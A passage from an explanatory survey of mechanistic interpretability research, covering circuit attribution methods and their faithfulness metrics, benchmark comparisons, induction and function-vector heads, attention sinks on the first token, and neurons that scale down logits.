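RelP still doesn't measure what would happen if a part were removed. In the small model, it gives the head a score of 4, the same as the ordinary gradient, because it treats the neuron as switched on. The neuron's bias gets −1, which brings the total back to 3. The neurons in Llama have no bias. Arora and colleagues therefore used RelP only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits by ablation on the original model.

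### Frozen attention

The replacement model also holds each head's attention pattern constant. This makes scores simpler to compute, but they leave out any effect a part has by changing where a head attends.

In the indirect-object circuit, an attribution with frozen attention patterns shows that the name mover copied "Mary", but it leaves out a central step, in which earlier heads caused the name mover to choose that name. Suppose the name mover would give "Mary" and "John" equal attention, but earlier heads lower the attention score for "John" by 2. If we consider only the two names, attention to "Mary" rises from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

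Researchers at Anthropic responded in 2025 by attributing the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is a product of a query and a key. Since each stream is a sum of contributions, the score is one too:

$$\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(W_Q\,\Delta_{t,i})\cdot(W_K\,\Delta_{s,j}).$$

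Each term pairs a contribution $\Delta_{t,i}$ at the position that attends with a contribution $\Delta_{s,j}$ at the position it attends to. The Anthropic researchers used learned features as the contributions, but the same algebra works for the outputs of heads and neurons. In the example, the term that pairs "John is the repeated name" at the last position with "this is John" at the earlier one should be large and negative.

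This explains the score but only part of the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at every other position. The number of terms is also a difficulty, because a hundred contributions on each side make 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. A large term matters only if the head moves something that affects the output, so one also has to trace the OV half.

### Averaging over contexts: the J-lens

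The methods that use gradients so far explain one prompt, or a set of similar ones. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic averaged gradients over many unrelated texts to find out what an activation generally makes a model more likely to produce. They call the result the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer they compute

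$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s\le t}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L(t)}{\partial\, h_\ell(s)}.$$

The fraction is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian. It shows how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ would change the final stream at position $t$, which is either the same position or a later one. The mean runs over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. One then reads off tokens as with the logit lens:

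$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Suppose the neuron in the small model is on in only one context out of ten. The average gradient of the logit difference just before the neuron is then (1.1, −1), so the head's output has a J-lens score of 2.2. This is lower than the head's total effect of 3 on this prompt, where the neuron is on, because the average mostly reflects the nine contexts where the neuron is off. The J-lens therefore does not replace a circuit analysis, but unlike the logit lens, it accounts for typical indirect effects, including those on later tokens.

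Most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens appears to come from later tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cites the paper's comparisons, in which versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review also explains why averaged gradients might work better than the regression used in the tuned lens. Regression learns which final states tend to follow an intermediate one, so it picks up associated ideas that the model has yet to compute. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, too small to set off that further processing.

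The J-lens has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to positions with unreliable gradients. To build their J++ lens, they group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group and learn weights that mostly discard the bad groups. They also use RelP-style rules in the backward pass. They report that the new lens more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

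The method may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every GPT-2 layer tested. According to the review, errors in the directions will probably also matter more for changing a model than for reading from it. For example, removing an inaccurate direction takes away only part of the concept.

### Why the scores don't add up

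Once each part has a score, one might want to add the scores together. The following table gives the scores in the small model for two baselines. In one, the head writes nothing, and in the other it writes (1, 0), as it did on the second prompt. The neuron is off in both.

| Method | Head, from (0, 0) | Head, from (1, 0) | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation or patching | 3 | 2 | 1 |
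| Gradient times change | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Actual change in logit difference** | **3** | **2** | |

From the zero baseline, the total effects of the head and the neuron are 3 and 1. They add up to 4, while the logit difference is 3, because both effects include the path from the head through the neuron. Integrated gradients estimates total effects correctly, so its scores also count this path twice. Only direct effects can be added across layers without double counting. From the (1, 0) baseline, even the simple gradient is exact for the head, because the neuron stays on for the whole route.

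When tracing connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues avoid the double counting by blocking gradients that pass through other neurons. This leaves only the direct effect of one neuron on another, including any effect carried by an attention head. Circuits built from these direct effects were more faithful than circuits built from total effects.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Since individual scores can mislead, researchers also test the circuit as a whole. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit $C$ runs normally and everything else is ablated. Let $M$ be the full model, $M\setminus C$ everything outside the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated. Then

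$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C)=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better because it means that less of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed.

If the circuit is the head alone, zero-ablating the neuron leaves a logit difference of 2 out of 3, so faithfulness is 0.67. Zero-ablating the head instead leaves a logit difference of 0, so completeness is 0, which is a perfect score even though the circuit omits the neuron. If the circuit is the neuron alone, faithfulness is 0, because the neuron does nothing without the head, and completeness is 0.67.

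The ablation value also changes these scores. If we ablate with values from the second prompt, the empty model has a logit difference of 1. The head alone gives 2 and the full model gives 3, so faithfulness is $(2-1)/(3-1) = 0.5$, down from 0.67 for the same model and circuit.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that normally suppress the right answer, so the circuit favours that answer more strongly than the full model does.

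Even a circuit that scores well on both measures may consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for this by removing a circuit found for one task and measuring the damage to others. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest was among the most effective ways to disable the target behaviour on four of five tasks, but on three of the five it damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target. The same heads often ranked near the top for different tasks.

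### How the methods rank now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares ways of finding circuits on the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

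Here $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections. A higher CPR is better, and overshooting the full model raises it. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour in either direction, so 0 is best.

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average in the original 2025 comparison, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, still recommended it as the default. The choice of ablation mattered a great deal. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when the replacement values came from a second prompt, but 0.29 when they were averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests circuits with second-prompt values.

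Patching each edge exactly was not always better than estimating its effect. On the same task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02 and random circuits 0.72. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow. They also note that exact patching tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

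Later in 2025, a shared task brought in new entries. Arad and colleagues report that the highest CPR scores came from an ensemble that averages the scores of several methods. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team did well on CMD by discarding edges whose scores changed sign when the team resampled the data.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the edge version of its method, which learns its scores by training, ranked first on the official leaderboard. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns by patching several parts at once. On the benchmark's public test data, Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and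 task, CMD was about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

The difference fits how each method is trained. Matryoshka attribution patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself and so learns which parts are necessary for the behaviour. No single method is best at present, and a researcher who wants to reproduce a behaviour may reasonably choose a different one from someone who wants to disable it.

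Results on the benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older and slower method that removes edges one by one as long as performance doesn't drop much. When the circuits were the same size, those from EAP-IG kept 2–15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models tested, while those from ACDC kept 79–99%.

Most of the benchmark's circuits also treat a whole MLP block as one part, so its rankings are weak evidence of how well a method finds individual neurons. RelP tied with EAP for the best average CMD on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.08. Its advantage over integrated gradients was clearer when Arora and colleagues used both methods to choose neurons for subject-verb agreement.

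Haider and colleagues searched for heads and neurons together. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they replaced the activations of 76% of the heads, half of the MLP blocks and 74% of the neurons with values from a second prompt. The remaining circuit still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. Earlier methods removed many heads but almost no neurons, so they did not show which neurons the task needed.

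## Induction: continuing a pattern seen earlier

Language models are good at continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" spans several tokens, including "urs" and "leys". The first time the name appears, "leys" is hard to predict. When "urs" appears again a few sentences later, the model gives "leys" a high probability. Researchers call this induction: after a sequence of the form A B ... A, the model predicts B. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do it.

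### How two heads continue a pattern

The circuit starts with a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "leys", this head reads "urs" and adds a vector identifying that token. If $e$ is a token's embedding and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ is the matrix for a head's OV half, the stream at that position becomes (leaving out the other heads)

$$x_{\text{leys}} = e_{\text{leys}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{urs}}.$$

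The vector now encodes both the current token and the one before it.

In a later layer, an induction head at the second "urs" computes a query from that token and compares it with the keys of earlier positions. Its score for attending to "leys" includes the term

$$\frac{(W_Q\, e_{\text{urs}})\cdot(W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{urs}})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

After training, this term is large when the current token matches the one before "leys". If the matching position scores 8 and 99 other positions score 0, the matching position gets about 97% of the attention.

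The OV half of the induction head reads the token at that position and raises its logit by

$$u_{\text{leys}}\cdot W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, e_{\text{leys}}.$$

The QK half uses the information about the preceding token to find the right place, and the OV half copies the token there. This doesn't depend on "leys" being a common continuation of "urs", so the same two heads can also continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

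Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output affects the later head's key. The equivalents for the query and the value are Q-composition and V-composition. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like one head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. V-composition made little difference in the two-layer model they studied.

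Induction can also use Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends from the current "urs" to the previous one and copies the position of that earlier token to the current one. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This works only in models that store position information in the residual stream.

### Why one attention layer cannot do the same

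In a model with a single attention layer, the stream at "leys" contains only that token and perhaps its position when the head computes its key. The attention score therefore depends on

$$(W_Q\, e_{\text{urs}})\cdot(W_K\, e_{\text{leys}}),$$

which is a fixed number for that pair of tokens. Training can make it large if "leys" often follows "urs". But if the text pairs two unrelated words, such as "lamp seven", the head has no way to tell that this "seven" came after "lamp". More heads in the same layer wouldn't help, because they all read the stream before any of them has written to it.

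One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied tokens. These heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised those tokens' logits.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the key from the position before:

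$$k'_j = \alpha k_j + (1-\alpha)k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. This gives the head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models had not, and two-layer models improved earlier in training than usual.

### The original evidence

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in a two-layer model with no neurons. When they gave it random tokens repeated three times, these heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The researchers also found that every induction head's matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, which means, roughly, that tokens tend to match themselves and raise their own logits. They treated this as strong evidence rather than proof.

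They later corrected their diagram of how the heads connect. A software bug had hidden some of the composition, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The same paper points out that gradients can miss the previous-token head's contribution. In the example above, 97% of the attention is already on "leys", so a small change in the score barely changes the attention, because the slope is $0.97\times0.03$, or about 0.03. Yet removing the previous-token head would cut that attention to about 1%, since all 100 positions would then have the same score.

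Olsson and colleagues extended the work to 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They could not identify the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions, by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times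 as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. The researchers called this a phase change.

Two things can form together without one causing the other, so the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where in-context learning could also come from heads and neurons working together. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there was correlational.

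"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes heads in large models that do more than copy text literally. One attended to the corresponding word in another language, and another matched lines with the same sequence of categories, such as a month followed by an animal. Both also passed the test on random tokens. This made it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, which was the paper's main hypothesis.

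Later experiments on small models tied the drop in loss more directly to the circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a toy model to 19 parameters and found that three of them, which together form an induction head, drove the drop. The head formed slightly sooner when only those three were trained. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) blocked the first layer's heads from directly affecting the output of a trained two-layer model. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so those heads mattered mainly through their effect on the second layer.

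It is still unclear what part MLPs play in induction. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares removing the strongest induction head with removing the whole MLP block in the same layer. In the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), a copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP block. An MLP block is much larger than a head and may do many other things the model needs, so the larger drop doesn't show that its neurons perform induction. But some neurons do respond to induction, and an account of copying that covers only heads may be incomplete.

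### Induction heads and few-shot learning

"In-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, a narrower meaning than lower loss later in a text. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new case. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". An induction head that only copies literally can't produce that answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

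Research published in 2023 and 2024 identified another kind of head that helps with such tasks, called a function-vector head. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert that average into a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled. If this makes the model more likely to answer correctly, the head's output carries information about the task. Researchers call this output a function vector.

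Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still related, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

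This relationship can make an ablation misleading. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, even when they kept the top induction heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

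However, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads on the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. This was true in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore came from measuring two different abilities. It is still unclear how much induction contributes in heads that do both, because the experiment excluded them.

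Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later fell, while no heads changed in the other direction. They speculated that learning induction makes it easier to learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each. For one, called HAPAX, they excluded from the training loss any token that completed a two-token sequence seen earlier in the same text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and much of the training signal for copying. By the end of training, HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. A control run, which excluded the same number of tokens at random, showed that the number of missing tokens did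 not cause the drop. After 5,000 steps, the control model's accuracy on this test was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

HAPAX still learned to do few-shot tasks whose answers it could not copy. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Part of that lead may come from a learned tendency to avoid repetition, which helps when the answer is never in the prompt. On tasks where the answer was in the prompt, HAPAX usually did worse than the ordinary model.

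HAPAX developed function-vector heads without going through the sudden phase change, so this kind of few-shot learning does not require a sharp rise in induction. Induction heads might still help, since HAPAX had some, though they were fewer and weaker.

### How many heads a model uses

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted the heads involved in literal induction in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Each test sequence consisted of random filler, a random pair A B, more filler and then A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it attended evenly to all positions. The threshold for previous-token heads was 100 times.

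The table shows how often the model's top prediction was B, before and after removing each group of heads.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Induction heads | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy, full model | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Without induction heads | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Without previous-token heads | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.30% |
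| Without random heads | 4.40% | 2.20% | 1.30% |

Removing either group almost eliminates the behaviour, as one would expect if the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. But the full models rarely got the answer right, so these are drops of only one to five percentage points. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers was enough to cause most of the same drop. Xu gives the same random-head figures for both ablations, but they are a weaker comparison for the previous-token heads, which are more numerous and often in other layers.

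The control was also unstable in Pythia 1B. When Xu removed sets of 11 random heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, depending on the set. Removing just three induction heads reduced accuracy to 0.25%, lower than any of the random sets did, so those three do seem to matter.

The counts also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 50 to 10 raises the number of induction heads in Pythia 1B from 3 to 11, and removing all 11 reduces accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, two heads account for nearly the whole effect.

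### Induction in both directions

Some newer language models, called masked diffusion models, start with text in which some or all of the words are masked. They fill in the masked words over several steps rather than writing from left to right, so they can use text on both sides of a gap. If "X A Y" appears elsewhere in the text, even after the gap, they can use it to fill in "X _ Y" with A.

In *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), Catruna and Radoi trained small attention-only models of this kind and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. The diffusion models learned to use earlier and later copies about equally well. In the two-layer models, a copy typically made the correct token about 60 times as likely. One-layer models of either type showed almost no induction.

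The circuit has a next-token head as well as a previous-token head. At both the gap and the A in the complete copy, these heads write which tokens are on the left and right. Later induction heads match this information and copy A into the gap. Here the query can't come from the current token's embedding, because every gap contains the same mask token, so the circuit needs both Q-composition and K-composition.

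Catruna and Radoi separated the two directions with prompts that contained "X A Q" and "J B Y" and then asked the model to fill in "X _ Y". The left neighbour, X, supports A, and the right neighbour, Y, supports B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head moved the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head moved it towards A.

The diffusion models did better than ordinary models only when they were given nearby tokens on both sides. With only those on the left, the two-layer diffusion model did worse. These experiments used random tokens and models without neurons, so they don't show to what extent larger diffusion models rely on the circuit for natural text.

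### Previous-token attention spread over several heads

In Catruna and Radoi's models, one head did most of the previous-token work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a less tidy arrangement in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. Instead of starting with heads, they split each weight matrix into simple pieces:

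$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction, given by $V_c$, and writes another, given by $U_c$. The researchers trained the pieces so that only a few should matter on any input. Removing the others should barely change the output, even if an adversarial search chooses which of them to remove. A piece of an attention layer's query or key matrix can belong to several heads.

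In one layer, a head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so the usual method would label it the previous-token head. But other heads in that layer also attended to recent tokens. Much of this attention came from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Both were active on nearly every token and had substantial weights in several heads. Together they strongly raised attention scores at short distances and had a weak or negative effect at longer ones.

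When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the layer's heads that normally attend to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to average attention to recent tokens. On individual prompts, removing only the interaction between the query and key subcomponents also eliminated most attention to recent tokens.

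These ablations measured attention, so they do not show how much the model's induction depends on the pair. The query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing the query subcomponent would therefore disrupt both behaviours.

Calling one head in this model "the previous-token head" leaves out other heads that do the same thing, as well as the roughly 40% of that head's attention that goes elsewhere. Ablating the whole head would therefore remove only part of the previous-token behaviour, along with unrelated behaviour. The OV halves of these heads mostly read different directions in the stream, so the heads are not simply duplicates. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the work over several heads may let the model bring forward more information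 about the previous token than one head could.

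## Heads that drive neurons and neurons that quiet heads

An induction head predicts a token by copying it from earlier in the text. Predicting a word that has not appeared yet requires another mechanism. A head may detect a context and activate a neuron whose write vector raises the logit of the right word. In 2024, three papers described small mechanisms in which a head controls a neuron or a neuron controls a head. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 and models of a similar age, and later research has tested some of the findings in larger models.

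### Heads that activate word-predicting neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, began with next-token neurons, whose write vectors point strongly towards a single token. To find them in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, they scored each neuron by

$$s = \max_t\; w\cdot e_t,$$

where $w$ is the neuron's write vector and $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, which GPT-2 also uses as that token's unembedding column. They kept the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers.

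The researchers then ran 10,000 passages through the model and took the 20 that most activated each neuron. They trimmed the start of each passage as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. For a neuron that predicts "go", this reduced a news article to "while baseball stadiums can come and".

They scored each earlier head by how much its output $\Delta$ added to the neuron's input. With $r$ for the neuron's read vector, the score is

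$$A = r\cdot \Delta.$$

Neo and colleagues counted a head as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

Some heads activated a neuron in only some of the contexts where the neuron's word came next. One head activated the "as" neuron after "available as early" and "would reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such" or "whatever he wants so long". Two heads activated the same "number" neuron, one for rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and the other for identification numbers, such as "passport number". A description of the neuron alone would not show this difference, because its write vector is the same in both cases.

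To find more examples, the researchers gave GPT-4 the prompts on which a head was active and those on which it was inactive, and asked it to explain the difference. GPT-4 then used the explanation to classify ten new prompts. They scored each explanation by

$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right).$$

The first fraction is how often GPT-4 was right when it answered "active", and the second is how often it was right when it answered "inactive". Random guessing would average 0.5, and the mean for GPT-2 Large was slightly higher, at 0.575. In every GPT-2 and Pythia model tested, though, the mean was higher than for randomly chosen neurons. With only ten test prompts per head, some explanations would score well by luck.

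GPT-4's limitations may partly explain the low average. Neo and colleagues found heads that were active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase and the neuron's word came next, which is when induction heads work. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts shared no words or topic. GPT-4 gave vague explanations for these heads, for example that the text had "a more complex context".

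The researchers also zeroed individual heads. The probability of the neuron's word fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had been inactive. The difference was statistically clear in all three sizes of GPT-2 (the largest p-value was about 0.00001). The drops were small compared with the original probabilities, which may be because other heads respond to the same contexts or because backup heads compensate. Zeroing a head also removes its direct effect on the logits and its effects through other neurons, so the experiment supports a link between the head and the word but doesn't show how much of the effect passes through the next-token neuron. Patching only the path from the head to that neuron would measure this.

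### Attention to the first token as an off switch

A neuron can also control a head. Because its attention weights must add up to one, a head with nothing useful to read often attends to the BOS token. Let $o_s = W_OW_Vx_s$ be what the head would write if it attended only to position $s$, and let $\beta$ be its attention to BOS. Its output is then

$$\Delta = \beta\, o_{\text{BOS}} + (1-\beta)\sum_{s\neq \text{BOS}} \tilde A_s\, o_s,$$

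where the weights $\tilde A_s$ say how the head divides its remaining attention. If $o_{\text{BOS}}$ is close to zero, raising $\beta$ shrinks the output without changing what the head reads from the other positions.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the size of $o_{\text{BOS}}$ in a model with the GPT-2 Medium architecture. In the median head, it was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. $o_{\text{BOS}}$ is also the same for every prompt, because no text comes before BOS to influence it. A head that attends only to BOS therefore adds a small constant vector to the residual stream.

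They then looked for neurons that operate this switch. When a neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the stream, it changes a later head's query by $a\,W_Qw$. Leaving out normalisation, the head's attention score for BOS changes by

$$\frac{a\,(W_Qw)\cdot k_{\text{BOS}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $k_{\text{BOS}}$ is the key at the BOS position. Gurnee and colleagues dropped the activation and the constant divisor, and scaled $w$ to length 1 so that they could compare neurons. This gives

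$$h = w^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}}.$$

A neuron with a large positive $h$ should push the head's attention onto BOS, making it an attention-deactivation neuron for that head. A large negative $h$ suggests the opposite effect.

For example, suppose a head gives half of its attention to BOS, and a neuron raises the BOS score by 2 without changing the other scores. BOS then gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88% of the attention. The other positions' share falls from 50% to 12%, so the head's useful output falls to about a quarter of its original size.

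The score doesn't include the neuron's effect on the other positions. If the neuron raised every attention score by 2, $h$ would be just as large, but the attention pattern would stay the same. A neuron with a high score is therefore only a candidate and still needs a causal test.

Gurnee and colleagues tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input at one position and left the rest of the model's input unchanged. Where the neuron had been active, the head attended less to BOS and its output became larger. This happened on ordinary text, so the neuron does quiet the head in practice. The experiment did not measure how much this quieting changes the next token.

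### Where the off switch comes from

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) helps to explain why GPT-2's heads favour the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to each query, so part of the attention score depends on the position a head might attend to, not on the current token. Neurons in the first layer turn the first token's position embedding into a vector that matches this bias well in most later heads.

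In GPT-2 Small, heads in most of the later layers gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Removing the query biases reduced this to 25%. Giving the first token the second position's embedding reduced it to 2%, but removing the identity of the first token made almost no difference. GPT-2's heads therefore seem to have a built-in preference for the first position, which a neuron such as the one in layer 4 can strengthen or weaken at a particular token.

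Other models have the same preference but produce it differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many have no query biases or learned position embeddings. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that models trained with BOS always in first place came to depend on it. Removing BOS from one model's input almost eliminated its concentrated attention to the first position and raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so it typically gave the correct token about 130 times less probability. Models trained without BOS concentrated their attention on whichever token came first.

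If attention to the first token works as an off switch, a model with another way to turn heads off should attend to that token less. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a test of this by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model. They added a gate that could scale down each head's output separately, depending on the current token, and attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all the heads shared one gate value, it fell only to 30.1%, as one would expect if different heads need to be off at different times.

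A less direct alternative is to give each head an extra option in the softmax that takes up attention without contributing any text. When *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried this, some heads used the option, while others continued to attend to the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a similar option.

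Heads that spend most of their attention on BOS may contribute little overall. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reports that Sok and colleagues could remove such heads from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with a negligible effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A head could still matter for rare kinds of text that MMLU doesn't include. The BOS token itself is harder to remove because, as *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the rest of the model may depend on it even when some heads that attend to it are expendable.

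### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer whose write vector had less effect on the relative sizes of the logits than that of any other neuron in the model. Its weights were unusually large, which suggests that the neuron was useful, because training normally penalises large weights. A neuron in the last layer has no later heads or neurons to influence, so the only other way it could affect the output was through the final normalisation.

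This step, called LayerNorm in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma(x)$. Suppose the neuron's write vector $w$ lies in a direction that the unembedding matrix barely reads, so that $W_U^\top w\approx 0$. For a final stream $x$ that already has a mean of zero, the new logits are

$$\frac{W_U^\top(x+a\,w)}{\sigma(x+a\,w)} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+a\,w)}\cdot\frac{W_U^\top x}{\sigma(x)}.$$

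The neuron multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If it makes the stream longer, the factor is below 1, so the logits move closer together and the prediction becomes less confident. For example, suppose $x$ has length 5 and the neuron adds another vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, so each logit shrinks to 71% of its previous value. A logit difference of 3 becomes 2.1, and the leading token is still the top prediction but goes from being 20 times as likely as its rival to about 8 times.

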